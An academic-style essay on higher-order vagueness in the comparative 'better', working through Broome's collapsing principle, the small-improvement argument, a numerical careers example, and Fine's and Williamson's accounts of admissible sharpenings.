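# Higher-order vagueness and the admissible sharpenings of "better"

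## Vague comparisons of value and how sharpenings represent them

A word is vague when it has borderline cases, things to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Bald" is vague because some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and counting hairs would not settle the question for the rest. Comparative words such as "better" can be vague too. Many jobs are clearly better than others, but for many pairs of jobs there seems to be no settled answer about which is better, however much a person knows about both.

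Most vague words also have higher-order vagueness, meaning that the line between their clear cases and their borderline cases is itself blurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of twilight, which is borderline between day and night. Nobody can tell exactly when twilight begins, just as nobody can tell exactly when night does.

Many philosophers analyse a vague "better" by considering every acceptable way of making the word precise. On their account, one thing is definitely better than another if it is better on all of those ways. But "acceptable" looks as vague as "better", so it is unclear which ways should count.

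### Two careers and a small improvement

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, considers a choice between two careers, one offering travel and adventure, the other security and a regular income. He holds the adventurous career fixed and imagines a continuous range of secure careers that differ only in pay. A secure career is better than the adventurous one if its pay is very high and worse if its pay is very poor. In between, there may be a zone where neither verdict seems right. S (for "standard", Broome's word for the fixed item) will stand for the adventurous career, and B for one of the secure careers in that zone.

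It is tempting to conclude that S and B are equally good. Philosophers resist that conclusion with what they call the small-improvement argument:

1. S is not better than B, and B is not better than S.
2. B+, the same job as B with slightly higher pay, is better than B.
3. B+ is still not better than S.
4. If S and B were equally good, anything better than B would be better than S.
5. So S and B are not equally good.

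Step 4 is close to a point of logic, like the claim that if two parcels weigh the same, adding a gram to one makes it heavier than the other. Step 2 is hard to dispute. The argument therefore depends mainly on steps 1 and 3, and step 3 gets most of its support from cases where the improvement is trivial. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson describes Katie, who lives in Sweden and is choosing between an expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper beach holiday in Florida. If neither seems better, it would be very odd if adding 5 kronor (about 50 euro cents) to the price of the Churchill trip made Florida the better choice.

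In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) takes the argument to show that for some pairs it is false that either item is better and false that they are equally good. Many philosophers would infer that such items are incomparable. That inference assumes what Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis, which holds that two items are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. She rejects the thesis in favour of a fourth relation, parity.

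Both conclusions need a strong reading of "not" in steps 1 and 3, on which it is false that B+ is better than S. The intuition about 50 cents may support only the weaker claim that B+ is not clearly better than S. On the weak reading, step 5 is only the claim that S and B are not clearly equally good, which is what we would expect if "better" and "equally good" were vague. Nicolas Espinoza objects in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that vagueness produces. Elson concludes that, since everyone has to admit vagueness anyway, a philosopher who wants a separate phenomenon for hard comparisons of value needs to give a reason for it.

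### Sharpenings and truth on all of them

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, showed that we cannot give borderline sentences a third truth value, "indefinite", and then work out the value of every compound sentence from the values of its parts. Suppose a blob is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, since the two colours exclude each other. If the blob is also borderline small, "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both compounds join two indefinite sentences, so no rule that uses only the values of the parts can give both results.

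Fine's explanation is that some way of making "pink" and "small" precise makes the blob both, while no way of making "pink" and "red" precise makes it both. This is the idea behind supervaluationism. A sharpening, often called a "precisification" in the literature, is one complete and precise way of drawing the boundaries of a vague word. It is admissible if it respects the word's meaning and its clear cases. For example, an admissible sharpening of "bald" has to count Yul Brynner as bald, and if it counts Herbert as bald, it must also count any man with fewer hairs. A vague statement is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others.

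Suppose every admissible sharpening of "better" ranks career B above career S, below it, or level with it. Then "B is better than S, or worse, or equally good" is true on every sharpening, and so it is true. But if the ranking differs between sharpenings, none of the three options is true. Broome works through this result and notes that a precise sharpening might still leave some pairs unranked, and with such sharpenings the "or" statement could fail.

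Many people object to a true "or" statement with no true part. Fine thinks the objection has force but mixes two senses of "true". If "true" means true on one particular sharpening, a true "or" statement does need a true part, but then no sentence lacks a truth value. If it means true on all sharpenings, some sentences lack a truth value, and a true "or" statement no longer needs a true part. He compares "John went to the bank", said of a John who is after fish. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whether "bank" means the river's edge or the place with the money, although neither half is true on both readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Michael Tye's objection that an ambiguous sentence is not true as it stands just because it would be true however one disambiguated it. Fine's strongest answer is probably that a critic who rejects truth on all sharpenings needs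 some other account of why it is false that the blob is "pink and red".

### The careers in numbers

Suppose that adventure and income are the only things that matter in the choice, and that each career has a score for both. S scores 8 for adventure and 2 for income. The secure careers all score 2 for adventure, and B(y) is the one that scores y for income. A sharpening of "better" is a weight w on adventure, somewhere between 0 and 1, with the remaining 1 − w on income. On that sharpening the career with the higher weighted total is better. (Elson uses a toy model of the same kind for the two holidays, in which it is vague whether the "exchange rate" between price and adventure is 0.5 or 0.6.) The totals are:

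- S: 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w
- B(y): 2w + y(1 − w)

So B(y) is better than S exactly when y is greater than (2 + 4w)/(1 − w). The more weight adventure gets, the more the secure job has to pay to be better. It has to pay more than 6 when w = 0.4, more than 8 when w = 0.5, and more than 11 when w = 0.6.

Some weights are plainly inadmissible. At w = 0.95 the threshold is 116, so a secure job scoring 100 for income would still be worse than S. At w = 0.01 it is about 2.06, so a tiny rise in pay above S's would make up for losing nearly all the adventure. Anyone who understands the choice would reject both weights. This example treats the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 as admissible. The table gives the weighted totals at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

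| Career | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | Compared with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | |
| B(5) | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | definitely worse |
| B(7) | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | borderline |
| B(8) | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 | borderline |
| B(10) | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 | borderline |
| B(12) | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | definitely better |

For these careers, only the two end weights need checking, because B(y) is better than S at every weight below (y − 2)/(y + 4) and worse at every weight above it. So B(y) is definitely better than S when y is above 11, definitely worse when y is below 6, and borderline in between. At exactly 11, B(y) is better at every admissible weight except 0.6, where the two tie, so it is not definitely better.

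To apply the small-improvement argument here, let B be B(8) and B+ be B(8.1). B(8.1) is better than B(8) on every admissible weight, so step 2 is definitely true, yet both careers are borderline when compared with S. No weight makes steps 1 and 3 both true. Below 0.5, B(8) is better than S, and above 0.5, S is better than B(8), so step 1 is false in both cases. At exactly 0.5, S and B(8) tie, so step 1 is true, but B(8.1) is better than S, so step 3 is false. Only the weak reading remains, on which none of the three relations definitely holds between S and B(8).

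The model also gives a sense in which "better" has no sharp boundary. On each weight there is an exact income score above which B(y) beats S. "There is a score at which the secure careers start to beat S" is therefore true on every sharpening, but the score varies with the weight, so it is not true of any particular number that the change happens there. Fine treats the paradox of the bald man in the same way. On every sharpening, one hair somewhere makes the difference between being bald and not, but no particular hair definitely does.

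Weights are only one kind of sharpening, and real trade-offs need not be linear. Elson gives a case with no trade-off. Suppose a country's military strength depends only on how many men of military age it has, and 57-year-olds are borderline for military age. Country A has 20,000 more 57-year-old men than country B, and B has 10,000 more 50-year-old men. A is stronger if the sharpening counts 57-year-olds, and B is stronger if it leaves them out. The career example uses a single number, w, so that the admissible set is an interval and the question of where it ends is easy to see.

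### "Definitely", and vagueness about the borderline

Fine introduces an operator D, read "it is definitely the case that". In the simplest version, DA is true when A is true on every admissible sharpening, and A is borderline when neither DA nor D(not-A) is true. A can therefore be true on a sharpening where DA is not. At w = 0.45, for example, B(8) is better than S, but it is not true at any weight that B(8) is definitely better than S.

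D can be applied repeatedly, so DDA means that A is definitely definitely the case. If the admissible weights are exactly those from 0.4 to 0.6, the extra Ds add nothing. "B(12) is definitely better than S" depends on the whole set of weights, not on any one of them, so it has the same truth value on every sharpening. Whatever is definite is therefore definitely definite, and "definitely better" has no borderline cases.

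Fine imagines Herbert, a borderline case of a bald man, and James, who has a few hairs fewer. James may be a borderline case of a borderline case of a bald man. In Fine's notation, higher-order vagueness occurs when a statement of the form "A is borderline" or "definitely A" is itself borderline. Some invented words lack it. Fine makes up a predicate "nice" for numbers, with rules that make every number above 15 nice and every number below 13 not nice, and that leave the case of 14 unsettled. These rules fix where the borderline cases start and stop. But he thinks that most vague words in natural languages, if not all, are vague at higher orders as well.

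Crispin Wright regards higher-order vagueness as an illusion, and Diana Raffman has pointed out that speakers do not ordinarily discuss borderline borderline cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people avoid repeating "borderline" for the same reason they avoid repeating "million", which is that the result is confusing, though still meaningful. They add that "borderline" generates the same paradoxes as any other vague word.

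In the career example, no principle about the value of adventure explains why 0.60 should be an admissible weight and 0.61 not. It seems right that if one weight is admissible, a weight 0.01 higher must be too, but thirty-five such steps lead from 0.60 to 0.95, which nobody accepts. Appealing to the clear cases does not help, because 0.60 and 0.61 disagree about S only when the secure career's income score is between 11 and about 11.4. Excluding 0.61 therefore amounts to insisting that B(11.2), for instance, is clearly better than S, which is the point in doubt. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, says that a supervaluationist must settle, among other things, which precisifications are admissible before having a full theory, and that this is difficult in principle as well as in practice because of higher-order vagueness.

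Whether B(11.2) is definitely better than S or only a borderline case also matters to the person choosing. Many people find it plausible that in a hard case one may choose either option. If B(11.2) is definitely better, choosing S is a mistake, at least on the two values in play, but if the case is borderline, choosing S may not be a mistake.

Part of supervaluationism's appeal was that no particular income score marks where "better than S" begins to apply. But if the admissible weights are fixed at 0.4 to 0.6, "definitely better than S" begins to apply just above an income score of 11. Broome accepts a sharp boundary of this general sort. Anyone who found an exact threshold for "better" incredible will need a reason to find one for "definitely better" easier to believe. If the set of admissible weights has no exact ends, however, the phrase "true on every admissible sharpening" is vague,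 and so is supervaluationism's definition of truth, which uses that phrase.

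## Broome's account and the sharp boundary it accepts

In the career example, "definitely better than S" began to apply just above an income score of 11 because the example fixed the admissible weights at 0.4 to 0.6. Broome (1997) reaches the same kind of boundary without weights, by asking what is true of the options in the middle of the range.

Broome means his argument to cover comparative words in general, and he sets up every case in the same way. He compares one fixed item, the standard, with a continuous chain of items, each better (or redder, or more impressive) than the next one down. A reddish-purple patch can be the standard for a band of colour that runs from red through orange to yellow. The policy of preserving a rainforest can be the standard for a range of plans to exploit it, ordered by economic benefit. The items at the top of the chain are better than the standard, the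 standard is better than the items at the bottom, and in between there may be a zone with no settled answer. The secure careers, ordered by pay, form such a chain, with the adventurous career S as the standard.

### Hard and soft indeterminacy

Broome calls indeterminacy hard if, for more than one career in the chain, it is false that the career is better than S and false that S is better than the career. None of these careers can be exactly as good as S. If one were, every career that paid more would be better than S and every career that paid less would be worse, so only one career would be neither better nor worse than S. These careers are therefore definitely neither better than S, nor worse, nor equally good. Joseph Raz calls such options incomparable, and Chang's parity also fits the definition.

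Under soft indeterminacy, it is neither true nor false that the career is better than S, and neither true nor false that S is better than the career. This is ordinary vagueness, and B(7), B(8) and B(10) are examples.

Broome argues that incomparability and vagueness cannot occur together. If he is right, there cannot be a core of careers that are definitely incomparable with S and, at each end of it, a band of careers for which it is vague whether they belong to the core.

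### The collapsing principle and the prize

Broome's premise, the collapsing principle, concerns any two things x and y. When "y is better than x" is false but "x is better than y" is not, the principle says that x is the better of the two. He thinks this is obvious because the slightest asymmetry is enough to make one thing better than another, just as one object is heavier than another if the scales tip towards it at all. If the claim that y is better is false and the claim that x is better is not, there is already an asymmetry in favour of x.

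He supports this with a thought experiment. Canberra's suburbs are named after great Australians, and a judge has to name each new one after the greatest Australian still without a suburb. Of two candidates, Exe and Wye, the judge finds that Wye is definitely not the greater, but that it is not false that Exe is. If the two were equally great, the judge would probably toss a coin. Here the judge doesn't need to, because it would be quite wrong to give the suburb to Wye. Since the suburb goes to the greater Australian, Broome reasons that Exe could be such an obvious winner only by being greater, and that Exe must be greater whether or not there is a suburb to name.

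Broome can use this principle to show that a hard zone has no vague edges. Suppose that careers with income scores from 7 to 10 are definitely incomparable with S, and that B(10.5) lies on a vague upper edge.

1. It is neither true nor false that B(10.5) is better than S, because B(10.5) is on the edge.
2. It is false that S is better than B(10), because B(10) is in the hard zone.
3. B(10.5) is better than B(10), because it pays more.
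4. It is false that S is better than B(10.5). If S were better than B(10.5), it would also be better than B(10), which step 2 rules out.
5. By the collapsing principle, steps 1 and 4 imply that B(10.5) is better than S.
6. Step 5 contradicts step 1, so B(10.5) is not on a vague edge after all.

The same steps work for any career on the upper edge, and their mirror image works for the lower edge. So if there is hard indeterminacy, there is an exact level of pay at which "this career is better than S" switches from true to false. Broome does not believe that "better", or any other natural comparative with indeterminate cases, has such a sharp boundary, so he concludes that the indeterminacy in "better" is soft.

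Economists sometimes represent "better" by what looks like a precise relation with gaps. Amartya Sen considers societies that are better for some people and worse for others, and supposes that we can say only roughly how much each person's good should weigh. One society is "clearly above" another if it comes out higher on every combination of weights within the rough range. Broome points out that Sen calls one society better than another when it is clearly above it, but does not add that it is false that the first is better when it is not clearly above. If Sen completed the account in the natural way, he would treat each combination of weights as a sharpening, and the result would be soft indeterminacy.

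In his 2004 book *Weighing Lives*, Broome applied the argument to population ethics (Rabinowicz 2009, *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*). Many people feel that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse if the person's wellbeing falls within some neutral range. Suppose one world contains only Adam and Eve, and two others also contain Cain. His wellbeing is clearly inside the neutral range in one of these and on the range's vague upper edge in the other. It is indeterminate whether the world with the happier Cain is better than the world without him. But the world without him is definitely not better than the world with the happier Cain, since it is not better even than the world with the less happy Cain. The collapsing principle rules out this combination, so Broome concludes that no level of wellbeing is definitely inside the neutral range.

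Rabinowicz, who wants to keep the neutral range, notes that the principle is equivalent to the symmetry claim that it is indeterminate whether x is better than y only if it is also indeterminate whether y is better than x. He adds that Broome's argument excludes only definite incomparability, so it could still be indeterminate whether the worlds are incomparable.

### The lesser evil

Broome admits in section 9 of the 1997 paper that soft indeterminacy also has a sharp boundary. The boundary lies between the careers for which it is true that they are better than S and those for which this is not true.

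The collapsing principle is again the reason. In Broome's general version of it, x is better than y whenever it is more true that x is better than y than that y is better than x. If, as one would expect, it were nearly true just below the top of the zone that the career is better than S, and nearly false that S is better than the career, then the first claim would be truer than the second. The career would therefore simply be better than S and would not be in the zone. So at the top of the zone, "this career is better than S" has to drop abruptly from true to some degree of truth that is not nearly true.

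Broome finds such a transition hard to believe in and calls this consequence of his principle paradoxical. He accepts soft indeterminacy as "the lesser of two evils", because under hard indeterminacy the statement changes directly from true to false.

The jump is smaller, but this does not answer Broome's objection to hard indeterminacy. He denies that "redder than the standard" has a sharp boundary because he cannot tell where it would be, knows of nobody who can, and does not believe that redness has undetectable boundaries. A boundary between true and not true is no easier to find. Nobody could discover the exact salary at which the secure job stops being better and becomes a borderline case.

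### Greatervaluation

Broome tries to make the transition more gradual by grading the cases in the zone. B(10) and B(7) are both borderline, but B(10) seems closer to being better than S. He captures this with a rule he calls greatervaluation, on which one statement is truer than another if it is true on every sharpening that makes the other true and on at least one that does not. "B(10) is better than S" is true at every weight below about 0.57, and "B(7) is better than S" at every weight below about 0.45. So the first statement is truer than the second.

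Degrees of truth seem to bring the collapse back. As pay rises through the zone, there should come a point where it is truer that the career is better than S than that S is better than the career, and from there on the collapsing principle would make the careers definitely better. Broome avoids this by arguing that some degrees of truth cannot be compared with each other, an idea he adapts from Adam Morton, who applied it to the degrees to which things satisfy a predicate. B(10) is better than S at weights below 0.57, and S is better than B(10) at weights above it. Neither set of weights contains the other, so greatervaluation does not rank the two statements. If Broome measured truth by the share of admissible weights instead, every career scoring above 8 would be definitely better than S, every career scoring below 8 would be definitely worse, and the zone would shrink to B(8) alone.

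It is harder to accept that nothing in the zone is nearly true. B(10.9) is better than S at every admissible weight up to about 0.597, which is almost all of them. Most people would say it is nearly true that B(10.9) is better than S, but Broome has to deny this.

If it is indeterminate which of two statements is truer, we can ask whether that indeterminacy is hard or soft. Broome expects "truer than" to have the same structure wherever people use it. He therefore suggests that "truer than" is softly indeterminate between statements such as "B(10) is better than S" and "S is better than B(10)", softly indeterminate again between statements about which of those is truer, and so on to infinity. Morton assumed that the indeterminacy would eventually turn hard. Broome is not convinced, though he thinks it may disappear at some level.

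This suggestion does not fit easily with a fixed set of sharpenings. If the admissible weights are fixed, whether one set of weights contains another is a precise question, so a "truer than" that consisted only in containment would have hard indeterminacy. Broome offers greatervaluation only as a sufficient condition, which leaves room for a softer relation, but he does not describe one. Softness at every level would not blur the top of the zone either, because it concerns how statements inside the zone compare with each other, and B(12) is still better than S on every weight.

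### Counterexamples to the collapsing principle

Critics of the principle look for pairs in which one item is certainly not worse than the other but might be better or just as good. According to Garcia and Werkmäster (2024), the objections have often focused on borderline cases in which it is unclear either whether some property is relevant to the comparison or whether the things compared have the property.

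The best-known case of unclear relevance comes from Carlson's *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf has more rhetorical skill, and it is unclear whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. Beth is definitely not better than Alf, yet it seems indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. Broome replied in 2009 that the collapsing principle rules out this sort of indeterminacy, so Carlson's example assumes what is in dispute. That reply is consistent, but it gives anyone who finds the example natural no reason to believe the principle.

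Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, avoids the reply with a case in which relevance is not in doubt. He imagines that he prefers large countries for his holidays but does not otherwise care about size, so Russia is no more attractive than the United States for being larger. Ireland, France and China are equally good destinations in every other way. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is not false that France is better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is therefore definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large.

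In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, Gustafsson (2018) objects that the contradiction depends on Elson's further assumption that, other things being equal, one country is better than another only if the first is large and the second is not. A defender of the collapsing principle could hold instead that a borderline large country is better than one that is not large.

Elson can answer using sharpenings, as Broome explains in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022). Each sharpening of "large" draws a line at some exact size, and all the countries below that line are then equally good for Elson. Some admissible sharpenings draw the line above France, which makes France no better than Ireland on those sharpenings, so France is not definitely better. Gustafsson could still defend the principle by giving up this way of understanding "definitely", but Broome cannot. He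 now accepts that Elson's counterexample is sound and that the principle is not true in every case. He adds that the example is contrived, that he knows of no natural property that behaves like it, and that the principle may well hold in common cases.

Gustafsson's defence is limited, because he too thinks the principle implausible. He describes two prospective cavaliers who are alike except that one definitely has a full head of hair and the other is borderline bald. If baldness counts against a cavalier, the borderline bald man is certainly not better, but it should be indeterminate whether the other man is. Henrik Andersson's *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015) supports Broome with a related principle for single adjectives, on which someone borderline bald is definitely balder than someone who is not bald. Gustafsson answers that this principle faces the same kind of counterexample,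 so it cannot support Broome's.

The career example also contains a counterexample to the collapsing principle. B(11) is better than S at every admissible weight except 0.6, where the two tie. The principle implies that B(11) is definitely better than S, but the tie means that it is not.

These cases also suggest where the prize argument goes wrong. Suppose Exe and Wye are alike except for one deed of Exe's, and it is unclear whether that deed counts towards greatness. Exe should get the suburb, because choosing Exe cannot be a mistake and choosing Wye might be. This reason holds even if the two may be equally great, so the judge can be sure whom to choose without its being true that Exe is greater.

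In *A more plausible collapsing principle*, Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker version that allows for ties. If y is definitely not better than x, and x is not definitely not better than y, then x is definitely either better than y or equally good. France and Ireland satisfy this, and so do B(11) and S. The weaker version would still support Broome's argument. If B(10.4) and B(10.5) were both on the vague edge of a hard zone, B(10.4) would be at least as good as S. B(10.5), which pays more, would then be better than S and so not on the edge. Broome still does not adopt the weaker version, because he sees nothing attractive in it by itself and thinks there is no reason to keep it once the original has failed.

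### Gradation and Sartre's student

Without the principle, there can again be a definitely incomparable core with vague edges, and Rabinowicz and others have developed views that allow for one. In 2022 Broome argued against such a core from gradation. As pay rises through the middle zone, the secure career should come gradually closer to being better than S. Vagueness explains this, because the career is better on a growing set of sharpenings. Inside such a core, every career is definitely not better and definitely not worse, so greatervaluation can't explain any gradation there. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, since a believer in hard indeterminacy could explain gradation some other way. He has also weakened greatervaluation, because Andersson and Chang persuaded him that it is not a general truth. Many properties have degrees that do not come from vagueness, as when one definitely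 red thing is redder than another.

He then turns to choice. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to decide between staying with his mother, who badly needed him, and trying to reach Britain to join the Free French. Broome imagines the student choosing on two successive days. On the first, he can stay or travel by a reasonably safe route, and he stays. By the next day only a more dangerous route is left, and this time he goes. Neither choice looks wrong, since neither journey was better or worse than staying. But he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one.

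If the indeterminacy is hard, both choices are definitely permissible, and it is difficult to say what the student did wrong. Broome considers several explanations, including his own earlier suggestion that intentions tend to persist and Chang's idea that people can create new value by committing to an option. He finds that none covers a student who makes no such commitment, thinks again and changes his mind.

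If the indeterminacy is soft, then on any sharpening the safe journey is either better than staying or not. If it is better, the student was wrong to stay on the first day. If it is not, staying is at least as good as the safe journey and so better than the dangerous one, and he was wrong to leave on the second day. He made a mistake on every sharpening, so he definitely made one, although neither choice was definitely the mistake. Elson also argues that once the student has turned down the safe journey, he ought not to take the dangerous one. Broome disagrees. If both journeys had been definitely better than staying, the student ought to take the dangerous one even after wrongly turning down the safe one.

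Broome's reasoning works only if every sharpening ranks staying against both journeys. On a sharpening that left staying unranked against both, neither choice would be a mistake. In 1997 Broome doubted that such sharpenings were admissible, mainly because he had found no convincing example of a comparative with hard indeterminacy. Someone who believes in incomparability thinks "better" is such a comparative, so the case of the student will not persuade them.

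Elson claims less for the vagueness view on this point. He thinks nobody has a convincing theory of such sequences of choices, and that vagueness at least provides a framework for one. His main argument, that everyone has to admit vagueness anyway, does not use the collapsing principle. He defends this argument against anyone who accepts vagueness in general but denies that value words are vague. If giving £5 a month to charity is stingy for a rich person but not for a poor one, then a borderline rich person who gives £5 is borderline stingy.

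Chang argues that vagueness cannot explain how people settle hard comparisons of value. If the players in a game have to sort Herbert, who is borderline bald, as bald or not bald, they might as well toss a coin. If they have to decide whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, a coin toss seems out of place, and players who disagree have something to argue about. Elson replies that if they already agree that neither man was more creative, they can have no further reason based on creativity to prefer one. He admits that vagueness and definite incomparability might both exist, and argues only that believing in both is unparsimonious.

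### Whether the boundary survives

Once Broome stops treating the collapsing principle as generally true, he loses his 1997 reason for a sharp boundary. It can now be nearly true that B(10.9) is better than S. One might therefore hope that, as pay falls, "definitely better than S" stops applying gradually rather than at an exact salary.

Broome's 2022 account still implies a sharp boundary. It still equates definite truth with truth on every sharpening. Suppose the sharpenings form a crisp set, meaning that each way of making "better" precise is either in the set or not. Any career is then either better than S on every sharpening in the set, or not better on at least one of them. If it is better on all of them, so is every career that pays more. The chain therefore divides into careers definitely better than S and careers that are not, with nothing in between. A different range of weights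 would move the boundary away from 11 but would not remove it.

That argument does not use the collapsing principle, which fails at B(11) anyway. Greatervaluation does not help either, because even if B(10.9) is only a small range of weights away from being definitely better, it is still on the other side of the boundary from B(11.1).

The boundary is now easier to accept in one respect. In 1997, "this career is better than S" had to go abruptly from true to not nearly true, whereas now a career can cross the line by failing to be better than S on a few extreme sharpenings. But the boundary still matters to the person choosing. On Broome's view of permissibility, choosing S is definitely wrong above the line and only borderline wrong below it, so a trivial difference in pay can change the verdict.

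Broome also no longer has his explanation of why there should be a sharp boundary. In 1997 he could trace it to a principle about comparatives that he found obvious. In 2022 it follows from supervaluationism and the claim that the set of admissible sharpenings has exact limits. He assumes supervaluationism and does not argue for the claim about the set. Someone who finds a sharp boundary incredible could therefore accept nearly all of his account and deny only that the set has exact limits.

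## Accounts on which the set of admissible sharpenings is itself vague

Supervaluationists who reject exact limits usually answer that "admissible" is vague too. A weight of 0.5 on adventure is clearly admissible and a weight of 0.95 clearly is not, but there is no fact about exactly which weights in between are admissible. If so, the exact salary at which "definitely better than S" began to apply came from the decision to fix the weights at 0.4 to 0.6, not from the meaning of "better".

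Michael Dummett argued that vagueness of this kind is hard to eliminate. "Hill" is vague because no definite line separates hills from mountains. If we introduced a new word, "eminence", for everything that is neither definitely a hill nor definitely a mountain, it would be unclear where the hills stop and the eminences start. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, quotes this argument as a standard motive for believing in higher-order vagueness, and replies that the belief comes from misunderstanding ordinary vagueness.

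Fine thinks it would be unreasonable for vagueness to stop suddenly after the first order. If "Herbert is bald" can be borderline, there is no obvious reason why "It is borderline whether Herbert is bald" can't be borderline too. It is harder to say what the vagueness of "admissible" consists in.

### Fine's sequences of choices

To sharpen "better" in the career example, we pick a weight, say 0.5. Because "better" is vague, other weights would work equally well, so we also pick a range of admissible weights, say 0.4 to 0.6. If "admissible" is vague, other ranges would work equally well, so we pick a collection of admissible ranges, then a collection of such collections, and so on. Fine calls such a sequence of choices a boundary. Each choice must belong to the next, so the weight lies in the range and the range is in the collection.

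At a given boundary, whether something is definite depends on the range, and whether it is definitely definite depends on the collection of ranges. Suppose the collection contains the ranges 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.35 to 0.65. B(12) is better than S at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so it is definitely better relative to that range. But at a weight of 0.65, a secure job needs an income score above about 13.1 to beat S, so it is not definitely definite that B(12) is better. Vagueness stops at some order if every collection from that order up has just one member.

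Fine points out a difficulty with defining truth as truth at all admissible boundaries. Once we have a set of those boundaries, the definition is perfectly precise, so every sentence that is borderline at any level counts as a clear borderline case. The only alternative he sees is that the set of admissible specifications (his word for sharpenings) is "intrinsically vague". What our words mean would then be a vague fact about the world.

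Saying that the set of admissible sharpenings is vague goes further than saying that the word "admissible" is vague. On Fine's definition, a set is vague if it is not the case that everything either belongs to it or does not. The law of excluded middle, which says that every statement or its negation holds, would then fail for statements about the set. Supervaluationists wanted to keep that law, so relying on a vague set is awkward for them.

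If vagueness ends at some order, we could in theory remove it by putting enough Ds in front of every sentence. Fine finds this unsatisfactory because we might not know how many Ds to use, and our intuitions seem to run out after the second or third order. He suggests this may be because we see "blurred boundaries, not clear boundaries to boundaries". Adding the Ds would also lose connections between words, since Fine's blob on the border of pink and red is neither definitely pink nor definitely red.

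### Admissibility relative to a sharpening

Timothy Williamson thinks that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, but in his 1994 book *Vagueness* he showed how a supervaluationist could handle higher orders without Fine's collections of collections. A sharpening of a whole language gives a precise meaning to every vague word in it, including "admissible" (Williamson's term is "reasonable"). Each sharpening therefore also settles which sharpenings are admissible, and two sharpenings may settle it differently. Williamson restates the idea in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning* (2018), and adds that Fine no longer holds the supervaluationist view.

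A sharpening x is accessible from a sharpening w if x is admissible relative to w. DA is true at w when A is true at every sharpening accessible from w. Williamson borrows this accessibility relation from Saul Kripke's work on possibility and necessity, in which one possible world is accessible from another if it would be possible supposing that the other were actual.

The relation has to be reflexive, meaning that every sharpening is admissible relative to itself. Otherwise something could be definitely so without being so. If only the weights from 0.4 to 0.5 were accessible from 0.6, for example, B(10) would be definitely better than S at 0.6, because it is better than S at all of those weights. But B(10) is worse than S at 0.6.

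Suppose that accessibility is transitive, so that if x is accessible from w, and z is accessible from x, then z is accessible from w. Suppose that it is also symmetric, so that x is accessible from w whenever w is accessible from x. The sharpenings then fall into separate groups, with each sharpening accessible from every other in its group and from none outside it. All the sharpenings in a group therefore agree about what is definite, and D has no borderline cases, just as when the weights were fixed. Williamson objects that "definitely red" seems to give rise to the same paradox of small steps as "red".

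So if the relation is symmetric, D can be vague only if transitivity fails. It is natural for transitivity to fail, because small differences add up. If 0.5 is the right weight, 0.6 may be acceptable, and if 0.6 is right, 0.7 may be acceptable. But it doesn't follow that 0.7 is acceptable if 0.5 is right.

Another way to make D vague is to keep transitivity and give up symmetry. Susanne Bobzien has developed such a theory. As Rosanna Keefe describes it in *Modelling higher-order vagueness* (2015), every borderline case is also a borderline borderline case, and so on at every order. Keefe, who defends supervaluationism, argues that Bobzien's framework does not fit the structure of vagueness.

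### The careers with a constant step

We can adapt the career example just by replacing its fixed range of admissible weights with an accessibility relation. Every weight lies strictly between 0 and 1, since adventure and income both count for something. The weights accessible from w are those within 0.1 of it. This relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive.

From 0.5, the accessible weights are those from 0.4 to 0.6, so B(y) is still definitely better than S when y is above 11. At 0.45, "definitely better than S" begins to apply at about 9.3, and at 0.55 at about 13.1. So at each weight accessible from 0.5 there is an exact salary at which the secure career becomes definitely better, but that salary differs between weights. Supervaluationists can now say about "definitely better" what they said about "better".

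The trouble comes from repeating D. For B(y) to be definitely definitely better than S at 0.5, it has to be definitely better at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. To be definitely better at 0.6, it has to be better at every weight from 0.5 to 0.7, and to be definitely better at 0.4, it has to be better at every weight from 0.3 to 0.5. So two Ds require B(y) to be better at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, and each further D widens the range by 0.1 at both ends. The table gives the results, starting from 0.5, where "order" is the number of Ds.

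| Order | Weights that matter | B(y) is better than S when y is | S is better than B(y) when y is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | above 11 | below 6 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | above 16 | below about 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | above 26 | below 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | above 56 | below about 2.7 |
| 5 or more | all between 0 and 1 | never | 2 or below |

At order five, no secure career qualifies, however well it pays, because S is better than it at weights close enough to 1. For example, S is better than B(1000) at any weight above about 0.994.

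The only judgements that remain definite at every order are those that hold on every possible weight. For example, S is better than B(2) because it offers more adventure and the same income, and B(8.1) is better than B(8) because it offers the same adventure and more income. Every judgement that involves a trade-off between adventure and income stops being definite at some order.

Any smaller fixed step only delays this, because the weights have only a limited distance to cover. With a step of 0.01, it takes fifty Ds instead of five.

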